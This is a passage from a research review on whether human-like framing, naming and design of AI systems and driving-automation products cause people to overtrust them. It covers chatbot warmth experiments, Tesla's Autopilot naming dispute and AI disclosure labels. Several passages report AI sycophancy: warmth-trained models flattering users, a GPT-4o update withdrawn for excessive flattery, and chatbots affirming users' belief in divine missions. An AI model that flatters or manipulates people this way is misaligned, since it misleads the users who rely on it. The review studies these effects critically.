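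Managers may have missed the errors because they felt less responsible for finding them. BCG reports that managers' sense of individual accountability fell by nine percentage points, while the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by eight. They were also more likely to ask someone else to double-check the work. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles, one of the researchers, says that managers didn't necessarily think the work was good but felt that "it's already not my job". Campolo and Crawford worried that describing AI as beyond understanding would let its makers avoid responsibility. In this study, an ordinary job title may have let the people checking the AI's work do the same.

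Human-likeness alone can't explain the result. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, managers were most careful when they thought a human had done the work. If they had treated the AI employee exactly like a human colleague, they should have checked its work more closely than the tool's. They may have blamed it as they would a colleague but checked its work less closely than a colleague's.

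A second review could make up for a careless first one if the second reviewer is more careful. But managers may ask for one less often in a real office, where a colleague's time is expensive. In the control group, 98% requested another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

The effect may also be limited to certain workplaces. The State of Brand reports the problems among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. Success reports that these managers made up 23% of the 1,261 participants, or about 290 people, so each of the three descriptions would have had fewer than 100 readers. If the 18% figure comes from that group, it is much less precise than the full sample suggests. It may also not apply to companies where AI employees are still new, because managers there are less used to blaming them.

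## Building AI to act like a person

The largest experiment on human-like chatbot design found no effect on how much money people entrusted to a chatbot. Such design might be expected to affect trust more than human-like descriptions do, because a job title or an introductory video is a small part of what makes an AI seem human and appears only once, at the start. Chatbots also joke, sympathise and ask follow-up questions, and users encounter this behaviour in every message.

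### A more human-like chatbot

The first study in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot seem human. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, and 68% rated it at least somewhat human-like. When participants explained what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul, although 75% called the chatbot at least somewhat conscious when asked in a questionnaire.

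In the second study, they built four versions of the chatbot by varying two sets of features. The first was appearance and style. The human-like versions had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied how quickly they replied, while the machine-like versions had a robot emoji and replied promptly in a neutral tone. The second was manner, which was either warm and empathetic or factual and focused on the task. The study included 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, and all of them knew they were talking to an AI.

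People who used the version with both human-like sets rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than people who used the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). They also engaged with it more, by 0.25 standard deviations. The paper describes this engagement measure in one place as the number of messages people sent and in another as the average length of those messages.

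Participants then played a trust game in which they could send the chatbot up to 100 points, worth real money, and the researchers tripled whatever they sent. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002). An equivalence test ruled out a difference as large as 0.20 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes, is about −0.11 to +0.12.

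Participants received no false answers to accept or reject, so this result doesn't show that human-like design leaves overreliance unchanged. They also read that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, which gave them a reason to withhold money unrelated to its accuracy. The questionnaire did ask whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report no significant overall increase in stated trust. But the conversations were short, typed and about harmless subjects, so the results may not apply to medical advice, spoken conversation or months of use.

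The design changes also raised perceived human-likeness by only about a third of a standard deviation, and even the plainest chatbot was GPT-4o, which most people in the first study already found human-like. If each standard deviation of human-likeness increased trust by 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would have produced a difference in trust of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is small enough to be compatible with its results.

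### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the average hides cultural differences. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a potential friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human-like style but a factual manner had the opposite effect on all three. The researchers suggest that people in Japan are more familiar with human-like machines and so may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

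The researchers call these analyses exploratory, with good reason. Each version had about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five would still be statistically significant by chance. An upload problem also kept the researchers from filing their preregistration before they collected the data.

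The Japanese result is particularly hard to interpret because participants in Japan, like those in Egypt and India, did not find the most human-like version significantly more human than the plain one. Only participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States did. People in Japan may have disliked the emoji, the informal language or the delays without seeing the chatbot as more human.

The first study found a larger difference between countries. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the same chatbot an average human-likeness rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may reflect national differences in how people use rating scales. The gap is also weak evidence about trust, which isn't necessarily higher where people find a chatbot more human.

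### Why human-like design might still cause overreliance

Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies for their *Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. They describe a common argument that human-like cues make a chatbot appear caring or competent, which distorts users' expectations and leads them to rely on it too much. But they found few studies that connected this argument to observed behaviour.

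Human-like cues seem to improve people's impressions of chatbots. Ferrario and colleagues summarise a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which combined experiments on text chatbots and found that such cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses. Those responses included trust, attitudes, rapport and behaviour, and the effect varied with the type of cue and the task. The average therefore doesn't measure the effect on trust alone, or whether people accept more wrong answers. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes similar evidence from healthcare, where people reported more trust in chatbots that combined a human-like appearance with empathetic replies.

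People may also keep trusting a human-like agent after it makes mistakes. De Visser and colleagues found that people lost trust more slowly when the agent making errors was human-like. If the same is true of chatbots, a short experiment could miss much of the harm, because over time users of a plain chatbot would learn from its mistakes while users of a human-like one kept trusting it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). People who trusted such a model as much as before would then be overtrusting it. If a friendly manner encourages people to use a chatbot more, as the engagement results suggest, they will encounter more of its errors, and so accept more of them even if the share they accept stays the same.

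Some critics worry about a different kind of dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional overreliance on AI companions by signs such as compulsive use or the exclusion of other relationships. A person can depend on a chatbot this way without believing anything false. Evidence of such harm may justify laws on companion chatbots, but it doesn't show that users miss factual errors.

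### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Some participants got its answers in a neutral tone, while others got the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the greeting "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots.

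People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (a difference of 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). By this estimate, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept 67% of the warm one's (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%). This is the clearest evidence that human-like behaviour can cause overreliance.

However, warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement with right answers (0.66), though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The data give no reason to think the effect was larger for wrong answers, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that effect.

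Warmth also had no significant effect on people's accuracy, either overall or when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still get the question wrong by choosing one of the two other incorrect options.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Yazan and colleagues' analysis controlled for each person's confidence in their answers and general trust in chatbots, but they measured both after people had seen the chatbot's answers. If warmth changed either one, controlling for it could have distorted the estimate. The difference in warmth was also small. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

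Warmth also did not detectably discourage people from checking other websites. Most participants had fixed habits; 82 visited other websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, whichever version they used.

### Personalisation, first-person language and voice

The same researchers found a different pattern when an AI disagreed with human experts. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read that experts recommended a risk budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and its arguments were either general or explained through the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

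The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personalisation reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Perhaps praise and personal references made people suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over.

None of this detectably changed what people decided. Across the four versions, 54% to 60% of people who had initially approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. People readily deferred to the AI, but the budget had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether they deferred too much.

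Human-like language can even reduce reliance. Yazan and colleagues mention an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an AI search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person. Participants reported trusting it less, and they agreed with its answers less often. The effect of first-person language presumably depends on whether it expresses doubt or reassurance, so counting first-person pronouns would be a poor way to predict whether users will overtrust a system.

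The evidence is mixed on whether a human-sounding voice is more persuasive than text. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose patients from short descriptions and then played them an AI's opinion. The study used two voices, an expressive one with audible breaths and hesitations and a flat, mechanical one. Participants found the expressive voice warmer and more trustworthy but rated the two about equally competent (p = .89).

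When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, with no significant difference between the voices. But with only 162 disagreements per voice, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't rule out an effect of voice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they measured reliance but not overreliance. They cite an earlier experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices, even though the options stayed the same.

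### Competence and humanity

Human-like design did not change how competent people thought the AI was in either the voice experiment or the cross-cultural one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this may be why people trusted the more human-like chatbot no more than the plain one. If people rely on AI because they think it is capable, friendliness should affect their reliance mainly when it makes the AI seem more capable.

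*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separated warmth from competence. In one part of the experiment, 58 people talked to versions of a chatbot instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Quality increased | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
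|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence increased trust much more than warmth did. That comparison depends on how extreme each version of the chatbot was. A chatbot instructed to be incompetent may have given useless answers, in which case people were right to trust it less. Warmth still had some effect on trust at every level of competence, with no significant interaction between the two. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only by ratings, so they can't show whether warmth or competence led people to accept mistakes.

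Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also measured behaviour. They asked 410 Americans to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Half concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and half concerned experience, such as happiness and fear. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The same people judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice.

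People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Each extra ten points for intelligence went with about three percentage points more advice-taking (B = 0.31 per point, p < .001). People who attributed more experience to it took its advice less often (B = −1.04, p = .042), though Colombatto and colleagues describe this association as weak. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable because the model also included an interaction between the ratings.

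They also asked about consciousness. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to follow its advice (r = −0.10), yet they reported trusting its advice more in general (r = 0.25). Measuring trust only by questionnaire would therefore have made it seem that belief in AI consciousness increases reliance. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' companion video changed people's beliefs about AI's mind much more than their agreement with the AI's answers.

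These are correlations, and Colombatto and colleagues did not vary how intelligent or emotional ChatGPT seemed. People who have had good results from ChatGPT may both think it intelligent and follow its advice, in which case making it sound cleverer to other people might not make them more likely to follow its advice. People who have just followed its advice could also rate it as more intelligent to justify their decision. About half of the participants rated ChatGPT after receiving its advice, although their average ratings for intelligence and experience were similar to those of participants who rated it first.

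The study also provides little evidence about overreliance. The supposed ChatGPT answers came from earlier participants and were right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers (62.7%). Following more of the advice therefore couldn't change accuracy much on average, and final accuracy was 63.1%.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found no significant difference between trust in artificial agents and trust in human partners, whether researchers measured behaviour or attitudes. This suggests that being human does not itself produce trust, since people would then trust humans more than machines. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were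 other participants, who may have argued less well, but being human gave them no overall advantage.

Jones and colleagues also found that an AI can persuade people without being competent. Without feedback on their answers, people followed an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time. With feedback, those rates were 21% and 67%. People may rely on apparent competence, but they are poor at judging actual competence without feedback. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues' participants were no more likely to follow ChatGPT when its advice was more accurate.

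Some human-like behaviour may affect how much people rely on an AI by making it seem competent. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. Conversation is human-like, but it also gives the AI room to present arguments and answer objections. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, which suggests that social appeals also have some influence, but the researchers did not randomly assign advisers to flatter people.

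In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on the risks of human-like design, and that designers should match how human-like a system is to its abilities. This would help if users took human-likeness as a sign of ability. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a warm manner can leave perceived competence unchanged. A cold, fluent chatbot can also seem more competent than it is. Making a chatbot less human-like might therefore not stop users from overestimating its accuracy.

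Competence may matter less when people seek advice about relationships or mental health. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users might value an AI's apparent capacity for emotion more in those cases than when they compare populations. Kadambi and colleagues included relationship advice among their topics and found that topic explained little of the variation in ratings. But they didn't deliberately include bad advice, so it remains unclear whether a sympathetic chatbot would lead more people to follow such advice.

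## Product names and reliance in the field

Most experiments on AI framing last less than an hour, and participants lose little by trusting the AI too much, but drivers who overtrust a car's automation can die. Carmakers have sold systems with names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" that control a car's speed and keep it in its lane but require the driver to watch the road at all times. Engineers call these Level 2 systems, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that never needs a driver). A driver who takes such a name literally may look away or fall asleep, and sensors in the car can record some of this behaviour.

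### What drivers think the names allow

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports that each driver answered questions about the names of two Level 2 systems, picked at random from five. The interviewers did not name the carmakers or give any other information about the systems.

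According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names (Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). People were also much more likely to think they could safely look at scenery, read a book, text or talk on a mobile phone while using Autopilot. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Autopilot ranked highest for every behaviour in the survey, and the other four names differed less from each other.

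About 800 people answered questions about each name, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 percentage points. But many had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so the survey measured the effect of the name together with its reputation. An unknown carmaker might not get the same result with the same name.

The answers about hands were also nearly the reverse of the truth. Of the five systems, only Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers keep their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Autopilot warned drivers when it didn't detect their hands on the wheel. The names may therefore have led people to expect too much of Autopilot and too little of Super Cruise.

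The survey shows that a name can change beliefs, but it did not observe anyone driving. IIHS connects its findings to fatal crashes, including one in Florida in March 2019, when a Tesla with Autopilot switched on hit a lorry's trailer. Tesla's manual said that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel when using the steering function, but the car had not detected the driver's hands there. Investigators can use a car's records to establish whether Autopilot was on and whether the car detected the driver's hands, but not whether the driver had taken the name literally.

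Drivers also get distracted when using systems with less ambitious names. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users each of Autopilot, Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users*. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on. A car that steers itself well gives its driver less to do whatever its name, so the question is how much the name adds to the distraction.

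### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

The best evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, recruited 90 drivers from the Washington area who had never used a Level 2 system. Half received training on "AutonoDrive" that emphasised what the system could do, while the rest received training on "DriveAssist" that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to the same system, Super Cruise, in a Cadillac whose logos the researchers had covered.

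Within each half, a third of the drivers read a brochure, a third watched a video and a third went for a demonstration drive. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered many of the same questions again. Near the halfway point, the system reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel.

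| Outcome | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 44% | 84% |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind | 69% | 89% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake control | 23% | 6% |

Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would avoid a collision in all eight situations in the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the road. In most of them, the system probably would not have done enough. The group was also more willing to eat, hold phone conversations and drive faster than usual while using it. Drivers overestimated what the system would do if they stopped paying attention, even though 88 of the 90 correctly said that they had to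 pay attention to the road at all times.

The differences in hand and foot position show greater reliance, but not overreliance. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and both versions of the training included this. A DriveAssist driver who kept their hands hovering over the wheel may have been using the system less fully than its makers intended.

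Slow reactions to the handover would be better evidence of overreliance, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The researchers could analyse the reactions of only 76 drivers, so 23% is roughly eight or nine people and 6% is roughly two. Their main test, which counted any reaction slower than four seconds as unsafe, showed no significant difference between the two groups (p = .22). The sponsor's summary, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), reports the five-second difference but omits that test.

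The reactions are harder to interpret because the researcher sat in the passenger seat. Some drivers may have waited for instructions, and the researcher often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest reaction times. Drivers who had watched a demonstration were the least likely to react within four seconds (p = .043 for the type of training), and seeing the system work may have reassured them more than a brochure would have.

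Singer and Jenness also describe a German experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler that found clearer harm from introductory material, though only in a simulator. The drivers used a more advanced system that let them look away until it prompted them to take over. Those who had read an introduction promoting trust spent more time on another task, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

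### Separating the name from the training

The AAA experiment can't show how much of any difference was due to the name. The AutonoDrive brochure showed a smiling driver with hands behind head, while the DriveAssist driver's hands rested near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic about the system's abilities but read its limits quickly and flatly. In the demonstrations, the researcher raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for AutonoDrive. Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. In a later journal article, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (2024), Singer, Tefft and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to training that stresses capabilities and plays down limits.

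A follow-up could separate the effect of the name from that of the training by using both names with each kind of training. If drivers who learned about AutonoDrive from the cautious brochure were as overconfident as those who had the enthusiastic one, the name would explain most of the overconfidence. If they were as careful as the DriveAssist group, changing the name alone would achieve little.

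People may also recognise that a name is misleading. In the final questionnaire, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding might influence even people who recognise it as misleading. But they compared the groups as a whole, so the most overconfident drivers could have been among the 58% of the AutonoDrive group who did not say the name exaggerated the system's abilities.

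Driving the car did not correct the drivers' mistakes. Afterwards, the two groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision questions because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of that group who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

An earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems found the opposite. Drivers whose instructions left out the limits of a cruise-control system lost trust in it over three drives, and ended up trusting it less than drivers who had received accurate instructions. The results may differ because of what the drivers encountered. Most of the Cadillac drivers had no reason to doubt the car, because in half an hour on a quiet motorway in dry weather it seldom met a situation it couldn't handle. A driver may go for years without seeing the system's limits.

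### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over marketing that dated back to May 2021. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that both names were misleading and violated state law. The DMV announced in December 2025 that it had adopted the judge's findings (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

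The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV instead put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. By then, Tesla had changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

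Tesla had already sued to overturn the ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV presented no evidence that consumers were actually confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing warnings.

The ruling is about what a name would lead people to believe. The Daily Dot quotes the judge as writing that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without "constant, undivided attention". Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, supports that reading by documenting a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly refers only to systems whose users need not pay attention.

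The driving studies partly support each side. In Teoh's survey, the name "Autopilot" made people more likely to think unsafe behaviour was safe, though those people had seen no warnings. In the AAA experiment, nearly everyone who had just received accurate training knew that they had to keep paying attention, even if they had learned about "AutonoDrive", which fits Tesla's argument. But those drivers had to go through the training, whereas owners can skip a manual. The AutonoDrive group also overestimated the system's ability to avoid collisions, despite having accurate information.

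Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California customers sue together over Tesla's claims about its cars' hardware. The judges said the plaintiffs couldn't show that every buyer had seen the allegedly false statement. They did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the case continues. Researchers who study real customers have a similar problem, because they seldom know who saw which advertisement.

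### Before and after a renaming

No known study compares how drivers behaved before and after Tesla's name changes. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because Tesla changed more than the names. Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued both the Autopilot feature and its name in the United States and Canada. Tesla also now sells Full Self-Driving there only by monthly subscription, which may have changed who uses it.

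In October 2026, Tesla began calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) notes that the version Dutch regulators approved in April is more restrictive than the American one. If European drivers turned out to be more attentive, the software could be the reason rather than the name. Comparing Dutch drivers before and after October would avoid that problem, but existing owners may not have noticed a change on a website.

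In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers reported doing more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with automation. Misuse could therefore rise after a system is renamed even if the new name made drivers more careful. The study also found, unexpectedly, that trust did not appear to influence drivers' attention, so asking owners how much they trust the renamed system would be a poor substitute for recording what they do.

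### Chatbots as oracles

Since 2025, journalists have described users who treated chatbots as spiritual authorities. These users came to believe that a chatbot was a conscious spirit or was revealing a divine mission to them, which sometimes damaged their relationships. These are striking examples of deference, but we can't tell from them whether magical framing caused it.

The chatbot's replies are an obvious alternative explanation. If someone asks whether they have been chosen for a special purpose and the chatbot agrees, the answer could persuade them, whatever the product is called. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The product's name stayed the same throughout, so any change in users' beliefs over those days would have had more to do with the replies than with the branding.

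The user's state of mind matters too. Someone who is having a manic episode, or who already expects messages from spirits, might find revelations in any chatbot.

Magical framing can also result from the conversation. After weeks of uncannily apt replies, a user may start calling the chatbot an oracle, and the chatbot may adopt the role. A full transcript would show who used such language first, but not what the user would have believed if the company had presented the product differently. Many of the reports involve ChatGPT, whose name is partly a technical abbreviation, so these cases evidently don't require mystical branding. Apps that offer conversations with a simulated Jesus are no easier to interpret, because their developers change the chatbot's replies as well as its name.

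Case reports are also weak evidence of how common the problem is. Journalists write about people who came to harm, not about those who consulted the same chatbot as an oracle for fun and then forgot about it. Without knowing how many users of each kind there were, nobody can tell whether a particular framing raises the risk. The reports are still useful as warnings of what can happen and as a guide to what researchers should look for.

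### What a good field test would look like

A carmaker switching to a more modest name could introduce it region by region, in random order, without changing the software. It could then compare drivers in regions that had the new name with drivers in regions still waiting for it. This would be easier to defend ethically than giving some drivers a more misleading name, because everyone would eventually get the better one.

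Suppose that, over six months, warnings for inattention rose from 10 to 11 per 1,000 miles in the renamed regions and from 10 to 12 in the others. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the new name had made drivers less attentive. Compared with the regions still waiting, however, it would have prevented about one warning per 1,000 miles:

effect of renaming = (11 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −1

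The carmaker would need to count warnings per mile over all miles driven, including those with the system off. A modest name might persuade the most careful drivers to stop using the system, which would raise the warning rate among the remaining users even if nobody had become more careless. The carmaker should also analyse new owners separately, because a new name may have little effect on people who formed their opinion of the system years ago. Reaction times when the system hands back control would be more informative than warnings. Crashes would be more informative still, but they are too rare for all but the largest tests.

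A chatbot company could run a simpler test by randomly assigning new users to different welcome messages. One message might call the chatbot a magical companion, and another might describe it as software that predicts text. Both groups would use the same model and get the same information about its accuracy. Chatbots already make some errors that a computer can detect, such as code that fails a test or a link to a page that doesn't exist, so the company wouldn't have to plant any. It could log how often users kept faulty output and how often they rejected correct output.

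Researchers could give a random sample of users in each group the same optional task to see whether the groups differed in how readily they accepted errors or only in what they asked for.

Such a test could detect effects far too small for a laboratory study to detect. If users normally keep 20% of faulty suggestions, the company would need about 25,600 faulty suggestions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. It would need more if each user contributed many, but the company behind a popular coding assistant could still collect enough quickly. Companies often test which wording attracts more customers, so some may already have suitable data. No company is known to have published a test of whether a product's name or welcome message changes how many of its errors people accept.

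## What AI labels and warnings do to reliance

A welcome message could say that a chatbot is AI, or warn that it makes mistakes, instead of praising it. Companies and lawmakers hope that such notices will prevent overtrust. But the word "AI" could also increase overtrust if people expect AI to give the best answers.

### The bare label

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to rely on it too much. Participants in the experiment, who played for real money, followed the advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment.

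The experiment grew out of a variant of the trust game that Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner (2023) outlined in *Overtrust in Algorithms*. One player either keeps some money or hands it all to a partner, in which case the researchers triple it. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. Players get a new partner each round, and in one round they receive advice, supposedly from either an AI or an expert, based on that partner's past decisions. A control group plays without advice, which shows what people would normally do with the same information.

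If a player hands over €10, it becomes €30, and the player gets back either €15 or nothing. The player therefore gains on average only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. If the partner would have shared but the AI advises keeping the €10, the player misses a gain of €5 and the partner misses €15. Klingbeil and colleagues report that overreliance frequently harmed both the people who received the advice and third parties.

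Players had little reason to defer to the AI. In the game as outlined, it could base its advice only on the partner's record, and players who received only one piece of advice had no evidence that it was accurate.

Other experiments have not found that people favour AI advice. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis by Voorter (2026), 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, played a simplified version of the same game. They followed about 41% or 42% of the advice, whether it supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant (p = .551). Voorter reports that participants in the study by Klingbeil and colleagues followed advice from ChatGPT more often than advice from other people, even experts. Voorter's participants received advice in 32 rounds instead of one, which may have made its source less noticeable.

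In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, with advice from a GPT model. The students gave the advice about the same weight whether it was labeled "AI chatbot" or "expert". They also gave right and wrong advice similar weight, so their inability to tell good answers from bad ones was a bigger problem than the label.

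People may sometimes just want advice, whoever it comes from. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people followed moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether the advice was attributed to a chatbot or a moral adviser. They suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

The results also depend on what people think AI is good at. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* identifies people's prior belief that a source suits the task as a key influence on how receptive they are to its advice. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Hou and Jung in which changing only how the human and the algorithm were described could reverse which one people followed. Comparing "AI" with "an expert" therefore tests something different from comparing it with "another participant", and neither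 comparison shows what would happen if a company added an AI label to advice that previously had no label.

### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

A company could also avoid the word "AI" and call its product an algorithm or a computer program. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether such terms change how people judge a system. In their first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated qualities such as how complex, controllable and competent the system sounded, and compared its ability with a human's on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness.

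In the second study, 622 people read about a manager or a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated staff in a call centre. The system was described by one of six terms. Across the two studies, the term changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues point out that researchers have used all these terms for similar systems, so some disagreements between studies of trust in AI may come from differences in wording.

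But participants only rated systems they had read about. They received no advice, so the study could not test whether they would miss errors in it. Renaming a product might change its trust scores without changing how people use its advice, as in Leffrang and Mueller's experiment with a statistical model labelled "AI".

### Saying how well the AI works

Telling people how well an AI performs can prevent overreliance that the label alone would not. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with an AI adviser's help. Those who unknowingly had a poor adviser did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered after the researchers told them how well the adviser worked.

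People with a good adviser improved whether or not they knew how good it was. The disclosure therefore helped people with a poor adviser without stopping others from benefiting from a good one. The researchers attribute the overreliance partly to participants' expectations of AI. Everyone knew they were using AI, but this gave them no reason to doubt the poor adviser.

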